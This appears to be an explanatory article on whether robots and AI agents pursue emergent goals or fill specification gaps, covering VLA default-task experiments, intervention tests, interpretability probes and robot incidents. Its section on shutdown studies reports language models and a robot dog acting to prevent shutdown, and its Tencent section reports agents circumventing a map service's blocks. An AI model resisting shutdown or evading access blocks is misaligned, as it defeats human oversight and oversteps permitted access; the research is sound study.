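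The researchers then tested three remedies. The first was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. None of the six checkpoints produced a single "no start" with this prefix. Three completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success with proper instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The prefix specifies whether to act, but the instructions in the demonstrations had only specified which task to do. The policies seem to have treated the prefix as part of the task description too, since it often changed which task they carried out.

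The second remedy is a gate that checks whether the instruction changes the robot's movements, without interpreting what the instruction means. Before the robot moves, the policy generates two sequences of movements, one with the actual instruction and one with an empty one. If the two are nearly the same, the gate holds the arm still. Policies of this kind use random noise to generate movements, so the researchers first measured how much the movements varied when only the noise changed. They then set the threshold so that 95% of those differences fell below it.

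For the tuned GR00T checkpoint, the threshold was 1.179, and the median difference was 0.227 for "do something" and 2.670 for proper instructions. The gate stopped 199 of 200 runs with "do something" and allowed 197 of 200 runs with proper instructions. It worked well on five of the six checkpoints but failed on π0.5, where it allowed 34% of runs with "xxx" and blocked 22% of runs with proper instructions. Those blocked runs came mainly from three tasks, including π0.5's default. This is a weakness of the method itself, because asking the robot to do what it would do anyway changes its movements very little.

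The gate also checks only once, before the first movement. By step 75, the tuned GR00T checkpoint's next movements were so similar across instructions that 94.6% of comparisons between different tasks fell below the threshold, so a check at that point would have stopped legitimate work. The listed experiments don't test the gate on impossible instructions. The gate would probably let many of them through, since they read like real tasks and may well change the robot's first movements.

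Fang and colleagues use the same comparison for a different purpose, to make policies follow instructions more closely. Their method moves the robot further in the direction that the instruction suggests:

a = a(without) + ω × [a(with) − a(without)]

where ω is greater than 1. In LIBERO-CF, the simplest version raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%. It can't make a robot wait, however. With an empty instruction the two predictions are the same, the bracket is zero, and the robot does whatever it would have done anyway.

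The third remedy changes the training data. Jang and colleagues tuned GR00T again, this time altering about 15% of the examples. In those, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and replaced the demonstrated movement with staying still. They repeated the training with three different random seeds. None of the resulting checkpoints completed a task in 1,800 runs where the instruction was either empty, "do something" or "xxx", and success with proper instructions hardly changed.

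Whether the arm stayed in place depended on the seed. When the researchers added neutral sentences that had not appeared in training, the share of "no start" runs ranged from 87.5% to 100% for the first seed, depending on the input, but from 1% to 57% for the second and from 25% to 81% for the third. In nearly all the other runs, the arm drifted slowly without touching anything, which is a much smaller problem than performing an unrequested task. The 5 cm cut-off also exaggerates the contrast between seeds, because an average drift of less than 0.2 mm per step can exceed it over 300 steps, and the typical drift for the third seed was between 4.3 and 5.4 cm.

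The three checkpoints failed more seriously when instructions referred to absent objects. They started every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as the checkpoint without this training. They had learned to recognise meaningless instructions, but not to tell whether a task was possible in the current scene. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model should decide, on every input, what it is about to do and whether to start. They propose this as a research direction and have not built it.

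### Limits of the evidence

Jang and colleagues did all their runs in simulation, in one kitchen layout. None of the tasks was dangerous, and they did not measure harm. The results on swapped and impossible instructions come from two checkpoints with the same architecture. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often retraining would keep an arm still. They set the gate's thresholds using starting arrangements that included the 200 test arrangements, so the gate may do less well elsewhere.

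There is less evidence from physical robots. When GRASP Lab gave π0 a long string of random letters, the arm picked up marker pens. The lab suggests this may be because pens make up 16.67% of the objects in the model's training data. When the text was "xxx", the arm kept reaching for blocks. The lab ran over 300 trials but does not report how many used nonsense prompts.

Fang and colleagues tested a physical arm more systematically, although they gave it proper instructions. For most scenes they trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each of two others. In a scene with three identical cups, they told the arm to take the left or the right one, tasks it had seen demonstrated only once each. It touched the correct cup in 20% and 30% of trials respectively. This confirms that a well-practised task can displace a requested one on real hardware, but it doesn't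 show how often a physical robot starts a task without any request.

### Is the default task a goal?

The best reason to call the default task a goal is that the behaviour is well organised. Putting a bowl on a plate requires reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing in the right order, and π0.5 did this in 119 of 200 slightly different arrangements. The behaviour also recurs. Fast-WAM completed only 61 tasks without an instruction, but 53 were the same task.

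Organised movement is better evidence that a robot has learned a skill than that it has a goal. In *DeRail* (2026), when researchers replaced the instruction given to a model called LingBot-VA, the arm still grasped an object, but one that belonged to a different task. When they interfered with its vision instead, the gripper drifted right and slightly downwards. The policy had learned whole routines that familiar images could trigger.

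The default task can also change with the meaningless input. Jang and colleagues write that each checkpoint has the same most frequent task under all three meaningless inputs, but their counts show a small exception. With an empty instruction, Evo-1 put the bowl on the plate 70 times and on the stove 12 times. With "do something", it put the bowl on the plate 41 times and on the stove 42 times. The physical arm also changed tasks, taking pens after one meaningless string and reaching for blocks after another, but that case is less well documented.

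Different checkpoints also have different default behaviours in the same kitchen, so the kitchen alone does not determine what a robot does there. This difference is weaker evidence against a goal than it may seem, because two systems can have different goals.

The effect of random noise is more informative. When Jang and colleagues reran the GR00T checkpoints from the same arrangement with no instruction and changed only the noise, the outcome was the same in 47% to 65% of cases. If the arrangement had no influence, the overall frequencies suggest that two runs would agree about a quarter of the time for the tuned checkpoint and just under 40% of the time for the official one. So the arrangement matters, but noise often determines which task the robot does or whether it finishes one. Failing to finish may just be clumsiness, but a change of task between runs that differ only in noise is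 harder to reconcile with steering towards a fixed outcome.

The robot also abandons its default behaviour when given a proper instruction. In the swapped-task runs, the GR00T checkpoints completed a task other than the requested one in at most 1% of cases. A goal of putting the wine bottle on the rack should have interfered with the assigned task more often than that. In LIBERO-CF, the robot did continue with old tasks despite a different instruction, but it had not learned to follow that instruction in that scene.

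The training data explain much of the rest. A robot moves without an instruction because every training example contained movement. Four of the ten kitchen tasks involve moving the bowl, and in another part of LIBERO all ten tasks are to put a bowl on a plate. That probably explains why π0.5, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM share a default behaviour. π0.5 and Evo-1 were trained on all of LIBERO, and Fast-WAM probably was too.

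Frequency does not fully explain the default, though. The tuned GR00T checkpoint was trained on exactly 20 demonstrations of each kitchen task in its last round and still favoured the wine bottle. A regularity in the data can also have no effect. When Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square on every training image, using a different colour for each task, the policy learned nothing from the squares, apparently because it could already rely on the instructions. The default therefore depends on earlier training as well as on the latest data, and nobody has yet shown how to predict it.

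On this evidence, the default task is a habit that fills a specification gap. Under the ideal specification the robot would wait, but the design specification doesn't cover this case, so the policy repeats routines it learned in training. The default task would count as an emergent goal only if the robot still produced the same outcome under larger changes of circumstance than these studies made. Jang and colleagues varied the positions of the objects only slightly, and they did not test whether the robot would leave the bowl alone if it was already on the plate. In the earlier experiment with swapped objects, π0.5 mostly reached for the place where the object used to be, which suggests that it would fail a demanding test of this kind.

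## Tests that tell a goal from a gap

A robot that pursues a goal changes its actions when circumstances change, so engineers can look for a goal by changing the circumstances. An intervention test changes one thing, such as the position of an exit or the wording of an instruction, and keeps everything else the same. The result favours whichever explanation, a goal or a gap in the specification, predicted it better. Engineers need to write down the predictions before the test, because afterwards they can make almost any result fit either explanation. Unlike formal measures of goal-directedness, most of these tests don't require a mathematical model of the robot, only a way to repeat the run and count what happens.

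### Six tests and their predictions

In the table, "goal" means that the robot pursues an outcome nobody assigned, and "gap" means that it follows a rule or trained habit in a situation its specification doesn't cover.

| Test | Prediction if the robot has a goal | Prediction if it is in a gap | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the exit | Leaves by the new exit about as often as before | Goes to the old place, or leaves only as often as chance allows | Whether a robot that fails lacks the goal or the skill |
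| Block the usual route | Takes another route | Repeats the same movements at the barrier, or gets round it by chance | Whether a robot that stays put noticed the other route |
| Remove the supposed reward | Stops going there once it can detect the change | Carries on as before | Whether a robot that stops had a goal or a reflex that the reward triggered |
| Change only the instruction | Keeps pursuing the old outcome, or does the new task worse because of it | Does the new task | Whether the robot has a goal that gives way to instructions |
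| Add the missing rule | Reaches the same outcome in a way the rule doesn't cover | Stops, if the controller can use the rule | Whether a robot that carries on worked round the rule or never took it in |
| Repeat with new random seeds | Reaches the same outcome by different movements | Reaches different outcomes, or repeats the same movements | Whether a stable outcome comes from a goal or a rigid rule |

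A robot that pushes and turns at random will often get round a small obstacle, so getting past one does not show that the robot has a goal. Walter's tortoises got round obstacles without representing them. A better test uses a barrier that the robot can pass only by first moving away from the exit. A robot that follows a rule to steer towards light or open space will get stuck against this barrier, while one that plans with an up-to-date map will take the detour.

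Engineers can find out what draws a robot by removing the supposed reward, but this doesn't show whether the robot has a goal or only a reflex. If warm engines draw it to a car park, it will stop going once the cars are gone either way. If it keeps going, engineers can rule out engines as the reward, but the robot may still be pursuing something else, like the agent that collected more keys than it could use.

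Adding a rule works as a test only if the controller can use the rule. In a hand-written controller, an engineer can add a line of code that stops the robot at a boundary. A learned policy has no such line, and a sentence added to its instruction may not act as a rule. When Jang and colleagues told six VLA checkpoints not to move without a task, none held still, although their default tasks showed few signs of being goals. So a robot that ignores a new rule isn't necessarily resisting it.

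Changing only the instruction gives clearer results when each run is paired with one that is otherwise identical. Jang and colleagues paired runs with and without an instruction this way. In 180 pairs, the tuned GR00T checkpoint completed the named task in exactly one of the two runs, and in 179 of them that was the run with the instruction.

A new noise seed changes the random numbers that a trained policy uses while it runs, so it tests that policy, whereas a new training seed produces a different policy and so tests the training method. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the overall rates of unrequested tasks were stable across four noise seeds, although the outcome from a single arrangement often changed. Even a stable outcome is weak evidence of a goal. Instructions that mentioned absent objects produced the same pattern of outcomes in three policies with different training seeds and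 in a fourth trained without the hold-still examples. All four policies had started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same demonstrations, which is a likelier reason for the agreement than four identical goals.

### Moving the gap in the invented pen

The invented pen from earlier shows how much a short series of trials can establish. An engineer closes the old gap, opens one of the same size elsewhere, puts the robot in the middle facing a random direction, and gives it 30 seconds to get out. She runs ten trials, moving the gap each time.

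A robot that turns at random makes about three wall contacts in 30 seconds, each with a 2.5% chance of being at the gap. Its chance of getting out is

1 − 0.975³ ≈ 0.073, or about 7%.

Suppose an exit-seeking robot would succeed 80% of the time. The engineer has to fix this figure before the trials, perhaps by measuring how often the same robot reaches a marked spot within 30 seconds when somebody sends it there. If the robot then gets out once in ten trials, the probabilities of that result are

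exit-seeking: 10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000041

turning at walls: 10 × 0.073 × 0.927⁹ ≈ 0.37

The result is about 90,000 times as likely under the wall-turning rule as under exit-seeking. Someone who initially thought exit-seeking was 1,000 times as likely as the wall-turning rule should now favour the wall-turning rule by about 90 to 1.

| Successes in ten trials | Odds from the comparison |
|---|---|
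| 0 | about 4.6 million to 1 for turning at walls |
| 1 | about 90,000 to 1 for turning at walls |
| 2 | about 1,800 to 1 for turning at walls |
| 3 | about 35 to 1 for turning at walls |
| 4 | about 1.4 to 1 for exit-seeking |
| 5 | about 73 to 1 for exit-seeking |
| 8 | about 9.5 million to 1 for exit-seeking |

The time limit matters most, because over 15 minutes the two explanations would predict nearly the same behaviour. Moving the gap prevents a robot from passing the test just because it has memorised the way to the old one.

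The odds of 1.4 to 1 compare only the two explanations in the calculation, so an engineer who reported only the odds would miss a third that fits the result better. Four successes are unlikely under both, with a probability of about 0.6% for the exit seeker and 0.4% for the wall-turning robot. They are much more likely for a robot that follows walls. Starting from the middle, it reaches a wall after about 7.5 seconds and can then cover nearly 7 m of the 16 m perimeter, so it gets out in roughly 42% of trials and has about a one-in-four chance of exactly four successes.

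One success in ten trials is also consistent with a robot that wants to get out but is bad at it. If such a robot has a 10% chance of getting out in each trial, the probability of exactly one success in ten is 0.39, almost the same as for a robot that turns at walls. Testing in more pens may not help, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. They add that watching an agent in enough different surroundings can settle what it wants if the observer already knows that it always chooses the best action.

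The engineer can learn more by making the robot more capable, for example by fitting a sensor that detects openings from further away. If its success rate at getting out rises from 10% to 50%, the robot is using what it sees. A robot that turns at random would stay near 7%, because its chances depend on the width of the gap and how often it hits a wall. Even then, the engineer has shown only that openings attract the robot. A robot following a rule to steer towards the longest distance reading would improve in the same way, so she would need to test the robot with a barrier it has to detour around to tell that rule from a goal.

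### Language models and shutdown instructions

Researchers have clarified instructions to test competing explanations for the behaviour of language models working as software agents. Palisade Research, which studies how AI agents behave, had found that some models sometimes prevented a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. In 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. A clearer instruction should change the models' behaviour little if they wanted to keep running, but a lot if they could not tell whether the task or the shutdown came first.

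Researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems to solve and hand in together. When it asked for the third problem, it received a message saying that its next request would shut the machine down. If it complied, it could never hand in its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request at once, so a model that first saved its work counted as non-compliant. Palisade had counted only successful attempts to prevent shutdown, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

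| What the model was told | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning fits these results. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs it also wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so its behaviour may not reliably predict how it would respond to a shutdown it treated as real.

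In the last condition, the models had already handed in their answers, so avoiding shutdown could no longer help them finish the task. This works like removing the supposed reward. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist, but no model did. The result suggests that models resist shutdown as a subgoal of the assigned task rather than from an emergent goal of staying on.

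Palisade ran its own follow-up, varying the wording of the instruction and where it appeared. Compliance rose, but some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its set-up, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. Its researchers took this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. Even so, Palisade, like Google DeepMind, attributes the behaviour largely to a drive to complete the task and not to a general wish to survive.

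There is more disagreement about what a successful instruction proves. There are so many possible prompts that a patient researcher can probably find one that removes almost any behaviour. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work in other set-ups. Even in the same set-up, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

A commenter on the post raised the stronger objection that the model may well have recognised that staying on would help it with many tasks, and complied only because it gave explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would stop the current task, or because training has made the model preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the first reason, together with a tendency to follow instructions, was enough to explain the results, though they did not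 rule out the second.

The objection is right that a clear instruction can hide a subgoal without removing it. A planner that has reason to stay on will have that reason again whenever its instructions leave open whether it should. But instruction ambiguity and a subgoal can both be part of the explanation here, because the ambiguity left a gap in the specification and a subgoal derived from the maths task filled it. The experiment is evidence against a drive to survive strong enough to override clear instructions, at least in these three models and this set-up.

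In Palisade Research's later study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and was assigned to patrol a room. A person could shut the robot down by pressing a large red button. After seeing someone press it, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it. Palisade Research reported 2 of 100 with the instruction in a February post on X.

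A fall from 52 to 2 suggests that the instruction left out something important, as in the maths experiment. The two remaining cases could reflect misunderstanding, a subgoal that sometimes outweighed the instruction, or a weak preference for staying on. Giving the dog a patrol with a definite end, and pressing the button only after it had finished, would help distinguish these explanations. Ten physical trials are also too few to estimate the rate on real hardware precisely, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

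### Reading code and logs

Inspecting the controller can answer questions that more trials cannot. If an engineer finds only reactive rules in a hand-written controller, she can rule out a planner's subgoal as the cause. If the controller does include a planner, its log may show which target it had selected when the robot turned towards the door.

An engineer can read a controller's code to learn what it could do, and use a log to help work out which part of it acted. The most useful check is to replay the log by feeding the recorded sensor readings back into the controller on a computer and comparing its commands with those the robot carried out. If they match, the engineer can change one reading at a time. Suppose a robot in the 4 m pen turned towards the gap just as one distance reading jumped to 8 m. She replaces that reading with 5.7 m, the longest distance possible inside the closed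 pen. If the controller no longer commands the turn, the long reading caused it, and a rule for avoiding walls is enough to explain the turn.

If the replayed commands don't match the recorded ones, the cause may be the motors, the timing, or something missing from the log. A controller that uses random numbers will also give different commands unless the log includes its seed. A replay covers only the situations in the recording. After one changed command, the later sensor readings no longer apply, because the robot would have been somewhere else. Code and logs also don't show what the designers intended. For example, a rule that sends a robot through an open door looks the same whether the designers wanted it to go outside or didn't consider that the door might be open.

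### Looking inside a learned network

A learned policy's code mostly multiplies numbers set during training, so researchers look instead at the network's activations, the values each layer computes as the network runs. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a piece of information from those values.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, probed five VLAs to test whether the networks distinguish between types of instruction, such as a correct one, an empty one or one that forbids the task. The probes identified the type with over 99% accuracy. Yet some of these differences barely affected π0.5's behaviour. When instructed not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. In another test, naming a different object made no statistically significant difference to where the arm ended up.

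Removing the instruction entirely still reduced π0.5's success at the designated task, from 91.0% to 31.6% in LIBERO-Object, where the task can be inferred from the scene, and from 92.6% to 5.8% in LIBERO-Goal, where it can't. So the network needs some instruction and encodes the difference between "do" and "do not", but that difference hardly affects its actions. A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. If a probe on an escaped robot could tell "inside" from "outside", the network might only be encoding the robot's location, not a goal of escaping.

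To find out what the activations do, Grant and colleagues recorded them while π0.5 did one task, then copied them into the part of the network that generates movements while the robot was looking at a different scene. If the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm should have reached for the cup in the new scene, but if they represented a path, it should have moved to where the cup used to be. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the arm's movements were closer to those of the recorded task, while random changes of the same size had no consistent effect.

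The result varies much more across models. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. For X-VLA it was 99.8%, but only when the many steps that resembled both tasks about equally are excluded. With those steps included, and using a measure based on the gripper's velocity, it was 52.8%.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm. Copying in activations recorded during a block-stacking task made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials in which the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 trials. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With the copied activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, but without them it went to the new one. The late layers therefore seem to hold a target position, which the policy normally computes from the camera image.

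The same researchers also found something closer to a representation of a task. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and added a single pattern of activity to an early layer of the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. They calculated the pattern from the difference in activity between runs with the proper instruction and runs with filler. The model then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with filler alone and 139 with the instruction. It completed the task in 6 runs with a random pattern of the same strength and in 2 with a pattern from another task. Similar edits worked on three of the other four models, but not on OpenVLA-OFT.

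Changing the internal state changed which task the robot did, which is better evidence than a probe can give. But the activation pattern came from runs in which people had assigned the task, and the edit only restored something the policy could already do. The researchers did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction. Copied activations also differ from anything the network normally produces, which makes it harder to infer how the network works without intervention.

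The amount of change inside a network is also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, for example by reversing "left" and "right" or naming an object that was not there. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movements. In GR00T, reversing directions had some of the largest effects on the predicted movements but left the overall structure of the activations almost unchanged. Replacing an object's name with that of an absent object had about the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that a GR00T policy starts moving even when the requested object is missing.

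Restoring activations layer by layer takes a lot of computing, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Wulff and Cangelosi compared these estimates with the full measurements. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, where the estimates for reversed directions sometimes had the wrong sign. An investigator who relied on gradient estimates for π0.5 could blame the wrong layer. Both methods compared predictions with recorded demonstrations and did not let the robot act on its predictions. They therefore show that language affects the next movement, but not whether the robot would have done the right task.

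Neither study looked for a goal that nobody had assigned, but the editing method could be used to look for one. π0.5 often puts the bowl on the plate when it has no instruction. Researchers could check whether the pattern for that task appears in its early layers during those runs and, if it does, subtract it. If the arm then stopped or did something else, the pattern would be part of the cause. They would still have to put the bowl on the plate beforehand, or block the arm's usual path, to find out whether the pattern represents an outcome or only starts a routine.

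## What developers' accounts of the programming can establish

Outsiders can rarely run such tests because they have neither the robot nor its software. After most incidents they have a video and a statement from the company that built or operated the robot. The statement is useful because the company usually knows more about the controller than anyone else. But it often combines three claims: what people told the robot to do, what its controller does in that kind of situation, and why the event happened. Each claim needs different evidence, and a developer may be right about only some of them.

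### Instructions, controllers and causes

People mixed up these claims after a robot kicked an engineer in December 2025. He was wearing a motion-capture suit and rehearsing combat moves with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that copied him. Lam (2025) reports in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* that the two were facing the same way when he tried a kick, and the robot copied it exactly and hit him in the groin. On this account, the controller copied the engineer as instructed, and he got hurt because he was within reach of the robot's leg.

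The person who uploaded the video blamed a technical delay, according to Global Times' *Unitree responds to Musk-commented G1 robot ‘vicious kick’ video*. Unitree told the same newspaper that the buyers had developed the combat program themselves, which matters for liability but doesn't explain the kick. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), attributes the injury to a malfunction. If the robot copied the engineer's movements exactly, nothing malfunctioned, and the program had no rule about people within reach.

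| Claim | Evidence for a hand-written controller | Evidence for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| What people told the robot to do | A record of the commands and the selected program | The instruction it received, its training objective and its training examples |
| What its controller does in that situation | The code, and runs of it on the same sensor readings | Repeated runs of the same policy in the same situation |
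| Why the event happened | A log of the event, replayed with one reading changed | The same kind of log, with an exact copy of the policy and its random seed |

Developers often say "we did not program that", which is weaker evidence of an emergent goal than it sounds. With a hand-written controller, the statement can be true even though the code fully explains the behaviour, as with the wall-following robot that leaves its pen.

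The statement "we did not program that" is true of nearly everything a robot with a learned policy does, including its assigned task. For example, nobody wrote the movements a VLA uses to pick up a cup. The statement also can't rule out a learned goal, since nobody programmed the maze agent's goal of reaching the top right corner either.

More specific statements are more useful, up to a point. If the developers say that the training objective gave no points for leaving the building, and can produce the objective, then leaving was not the assigned goal, though it could still be a misgeneralised one. If they say that no training example contained an open gate, this establishes a gap in the training but not what the policy does when the robot meets an open gate. To rule out a goal of getting out, they would need results from trials in which they moved the exit or blocked the route.

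A developer's claim that it programmed a behaviour is easier to check than a claim that it did not. A company that attributes a robot's movements to a stored dance can run the dance again and let others compare it with the original video.

A developer's statement favours one explanation over another only if the developer would be more likely to make it when that explanation is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would blame an open gate after 90% of real accidents and 90% of staged ones. Blaming the gate would not change the odds that the accident was real. If the company would publish a complete sensor log after 30% of real accidents but only 3% of staged ones, publishing one would favour a real accident by ten to one. Sharkey's remark that Gaak had "surprised us all" fits every explanation of the exit about equally well.

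### Promobot and the open gate

In June 2016 a Promobot, a talking robot built to guide customers and answer their questions, left its test area in Perm, Russia. Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* relays the company's blog account from the next day. Engineers were testing a new positioning system that lets the robot avoid collisions while moving on its own. Somebody left a gate open, and the robot drove out onto the road, where it held up one lane for some 40 minutes. It travelled about 50 metres before losing power.

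Co-founder Oleg Kivokurtsev gave Dormehl a similar account in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*, but said an engineer had forgotten to close a door on his way into the office. The Washington Post (2016) again reports a gate, but says the blockage lasted about an hour. These differences hardly affect the explanation. Nothing in instructions to keep moving and avoid collisions would make a robot stop at an opening, so the instructions, the likely behaviour of the controller and the open gate can together explain why it left, without any goal of getting out.

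Kivokurtsev told The Washington Post that the robot "was learning automatic movement algorithms on the testing ground". He may have meant that engineers were developing the algorithms, or that the robot's controller was changing as it drove around. The robot could have learned something about the gate that day only if its controller was changing, and none of the three reports makes clear which he meant.

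Some press reports instead described the robot as seeking freedom. Dormehl wrote of its "quest for freedom" and its human captors, evidently as a joke, since he gave the forgotten door as the cause in the same article.

A reported second escape seemed to strengthen that story. Citing The Mirror, Live Science wrote that the robot had tried to leave again even though engineers had reprogrammed it, and that Kivokurtsev thought "we might have to dismantle it". An escape after reprogramming suggests a persistent goal only if the engineers had changed something that should have kept the robot inside. If they had adjusted its navigation without adding a boundary, a specification gap would explain a second exit just as well. Live Science doesn't report what they changed, whether the gate was open again or how far the robot got.

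Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt. Live Science points out that the robot got out a week after the company had announced plans to present a new model, and that the company's blog carried pictures of it blocking traffic, taken from several angles. The blog coverage is weak evidence of staging, because a company whose robot had really escaped would probably also use the attention. The robot's 40 minutes in a traffic lane are harder to explain, because it had stopped 50 metres from its lab and somebody was there photographing it for the company. That suggests the company may have prolonged the scene, even if nobody opened the gate on purpose.

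If the company staged the exit, the robot was doing what its owners wanted, so it was not off task. The second report, if true, makes staging or carelessness more likely, because a lab that had just caused a traffic jam had good reason to watch its gate. The report adds very little evidence that the robot wanted to leave.

### The dancing robot at Haidilao

A video that spread in March 2026 shows a humanoid robot dancing too close to a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Its hands hit the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes three employees holding the robot while it kept marching in place, until staff managed to switch it off. The customer who filmed it later said that the robot had not seemed to hit the table on purpose.

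Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to ThePrint's *A robot went rogue at a Chinese food restaurant in California*. Min's *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying* also reports the company's explanation that staff had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the limited space affected its movement.

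An employee gave The Mercury News a different explanation, saying that the robot had been doing its normal greeting and dance until someone accidentally activated a more vigorous mode (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). She also said that the robot was remote-controlled and that the only consequence was some spilled sauce.

Both accounts can be true. The company's explains why plates were within reach, and the employee's explains why the arms swung so widely. In both, the robot performed a dance that somebody had selected, in a place where that dance was unsafe. Neither account supports the idea that the robot had a goal of its own.

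However, neither account explains why the robot was so hard to stop. One employee held it from behind while trying to open its control app, and all three had to duck to avoid its hands. "Not out of control" may be accurate in the sense that the controller was running its program correctly, but it poorly describes a robot that three people were struggling to switch off. The robot now greets customers at the entrance, where it is less likely to break plates, but moving it there doesn't make it easier to stop.

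### A kick in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked a remote control out of its operator's hand. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) describes footage of the operator starting the robot's program. A few seconds later, the robot makes some rapid movements, turns towards him and kicks the remote away. He dodges another movement, picks up the remote and backs off. The robot then leans forward in what looks like a martial-arts bow.

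Several news reports offered causes for the kick. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) attributes it to faulty feedback in the control system or a miscalibrated motion sensor. It credits this explanation to "the developers" but names none of them and cites no statement. Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* cites unnamed experts who suggest a wrong response to a command, an error in the balance algorithm or a glitch in the robot's map of its surroundings. These five candidates cover most of what can go wrong in a robot, and someone who had never seen its logs could have listed them.

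The reports disagree about who made the robot, so it is unclear who "the developers" are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) credits researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while HuffPost Greece says that Unitree made the robot and that the kick hit the engineer's phone.

The operator would be the best source on the cause, because he would know which program he had started. A summary on Libero 24x7's *Cina, robot fuori controllo* names him as Eren Chen and says that he released the footage himself. Until he explains the cause, the video is better evidence than the explanations attached to it, and adn Noticias rightly notes that the footage does not show that the robot had formed an intention to attack.

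The video and the reports suggest the simpler possibility that the robot was running a stored martial-arts routine that included a kick, and the operator was standing where the routine needed empty space. Libero mentions preset sequences of movements, and such a routine would also explain the bow, which is a natural way to end it. A sensor fault could explain the kick, but the bow afterwards would be more surprising. Chen, or whoever wrote the program, could confirm that the kick was part of a stored routine by running the program again with nobody nearby.

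### Three accounts of the Tencent agents

The operator, outside researchers and the agents themselves gave accounts that can be compared for a group of software agents in October 2026. An informal research group called Swarmchasers found agents running on Tencent's cloud that were trying to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The agents made more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. They were looking for facts such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use, and when Amap blocked them, they tried other ways in.

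Tencent replied that the agents were part of its evaluations of other companies' models and had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*. The agents themselves answered through an inbox the researchers had set up for them. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a translated New York Times article, reproduces one of their answers.

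| Question | Tencent | Swarmchasers | The agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Evaluation of third-party models | Looking up facts about parks, museums and zoos | Answering a user's factual question |
| Which model was it? | Not Tencent's own model, Hunyuan | Probably not Claude | Often "Claude", made by Anthropic |
| Did the agents coordinate? | No evidence of it | No evidence of it | One denied it |

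The agents were most reliable about things that left a record. When they named the services they had tried to use, their answers matched what the researchers had observed. But they were probably wrong when they identified themselves as Claude. The researchers analysed their writing style and thought this unlikely. More likely, Tencent had given them the instructions used in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code". A language model can't inspect itself to find out who built it, so it tends to repeat whatever its instructions or training contain on the subject.

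The denial of coordination has a similar weakness. An agent that sees only its own task would deny coordinating with others even if an outside program were directing them all. The researchers found no coordination in the traffic, which is better evidence that there was none.

The agents also seemed to have read the researchers' preliminary report. They had begun to use the word "fleet", which the researchers had coined for them, so their answers were not fully independent of what the researchers had written. However, when the reporter addressed the agents as a fleet, the agent rejected that description in the quoted reply, which suggests that it was not just agreeing with the question.

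Tencent's most credible claim is that the agents were its own, because it had little to gain by admitting this. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that, before Tencent replied, the evidence linking the agents to the company consisted of IP addresses, the name of a proxy server and anonymous sources. Tencent's assurance that Hunyuan was not involved needs more support because it protects the company's product.

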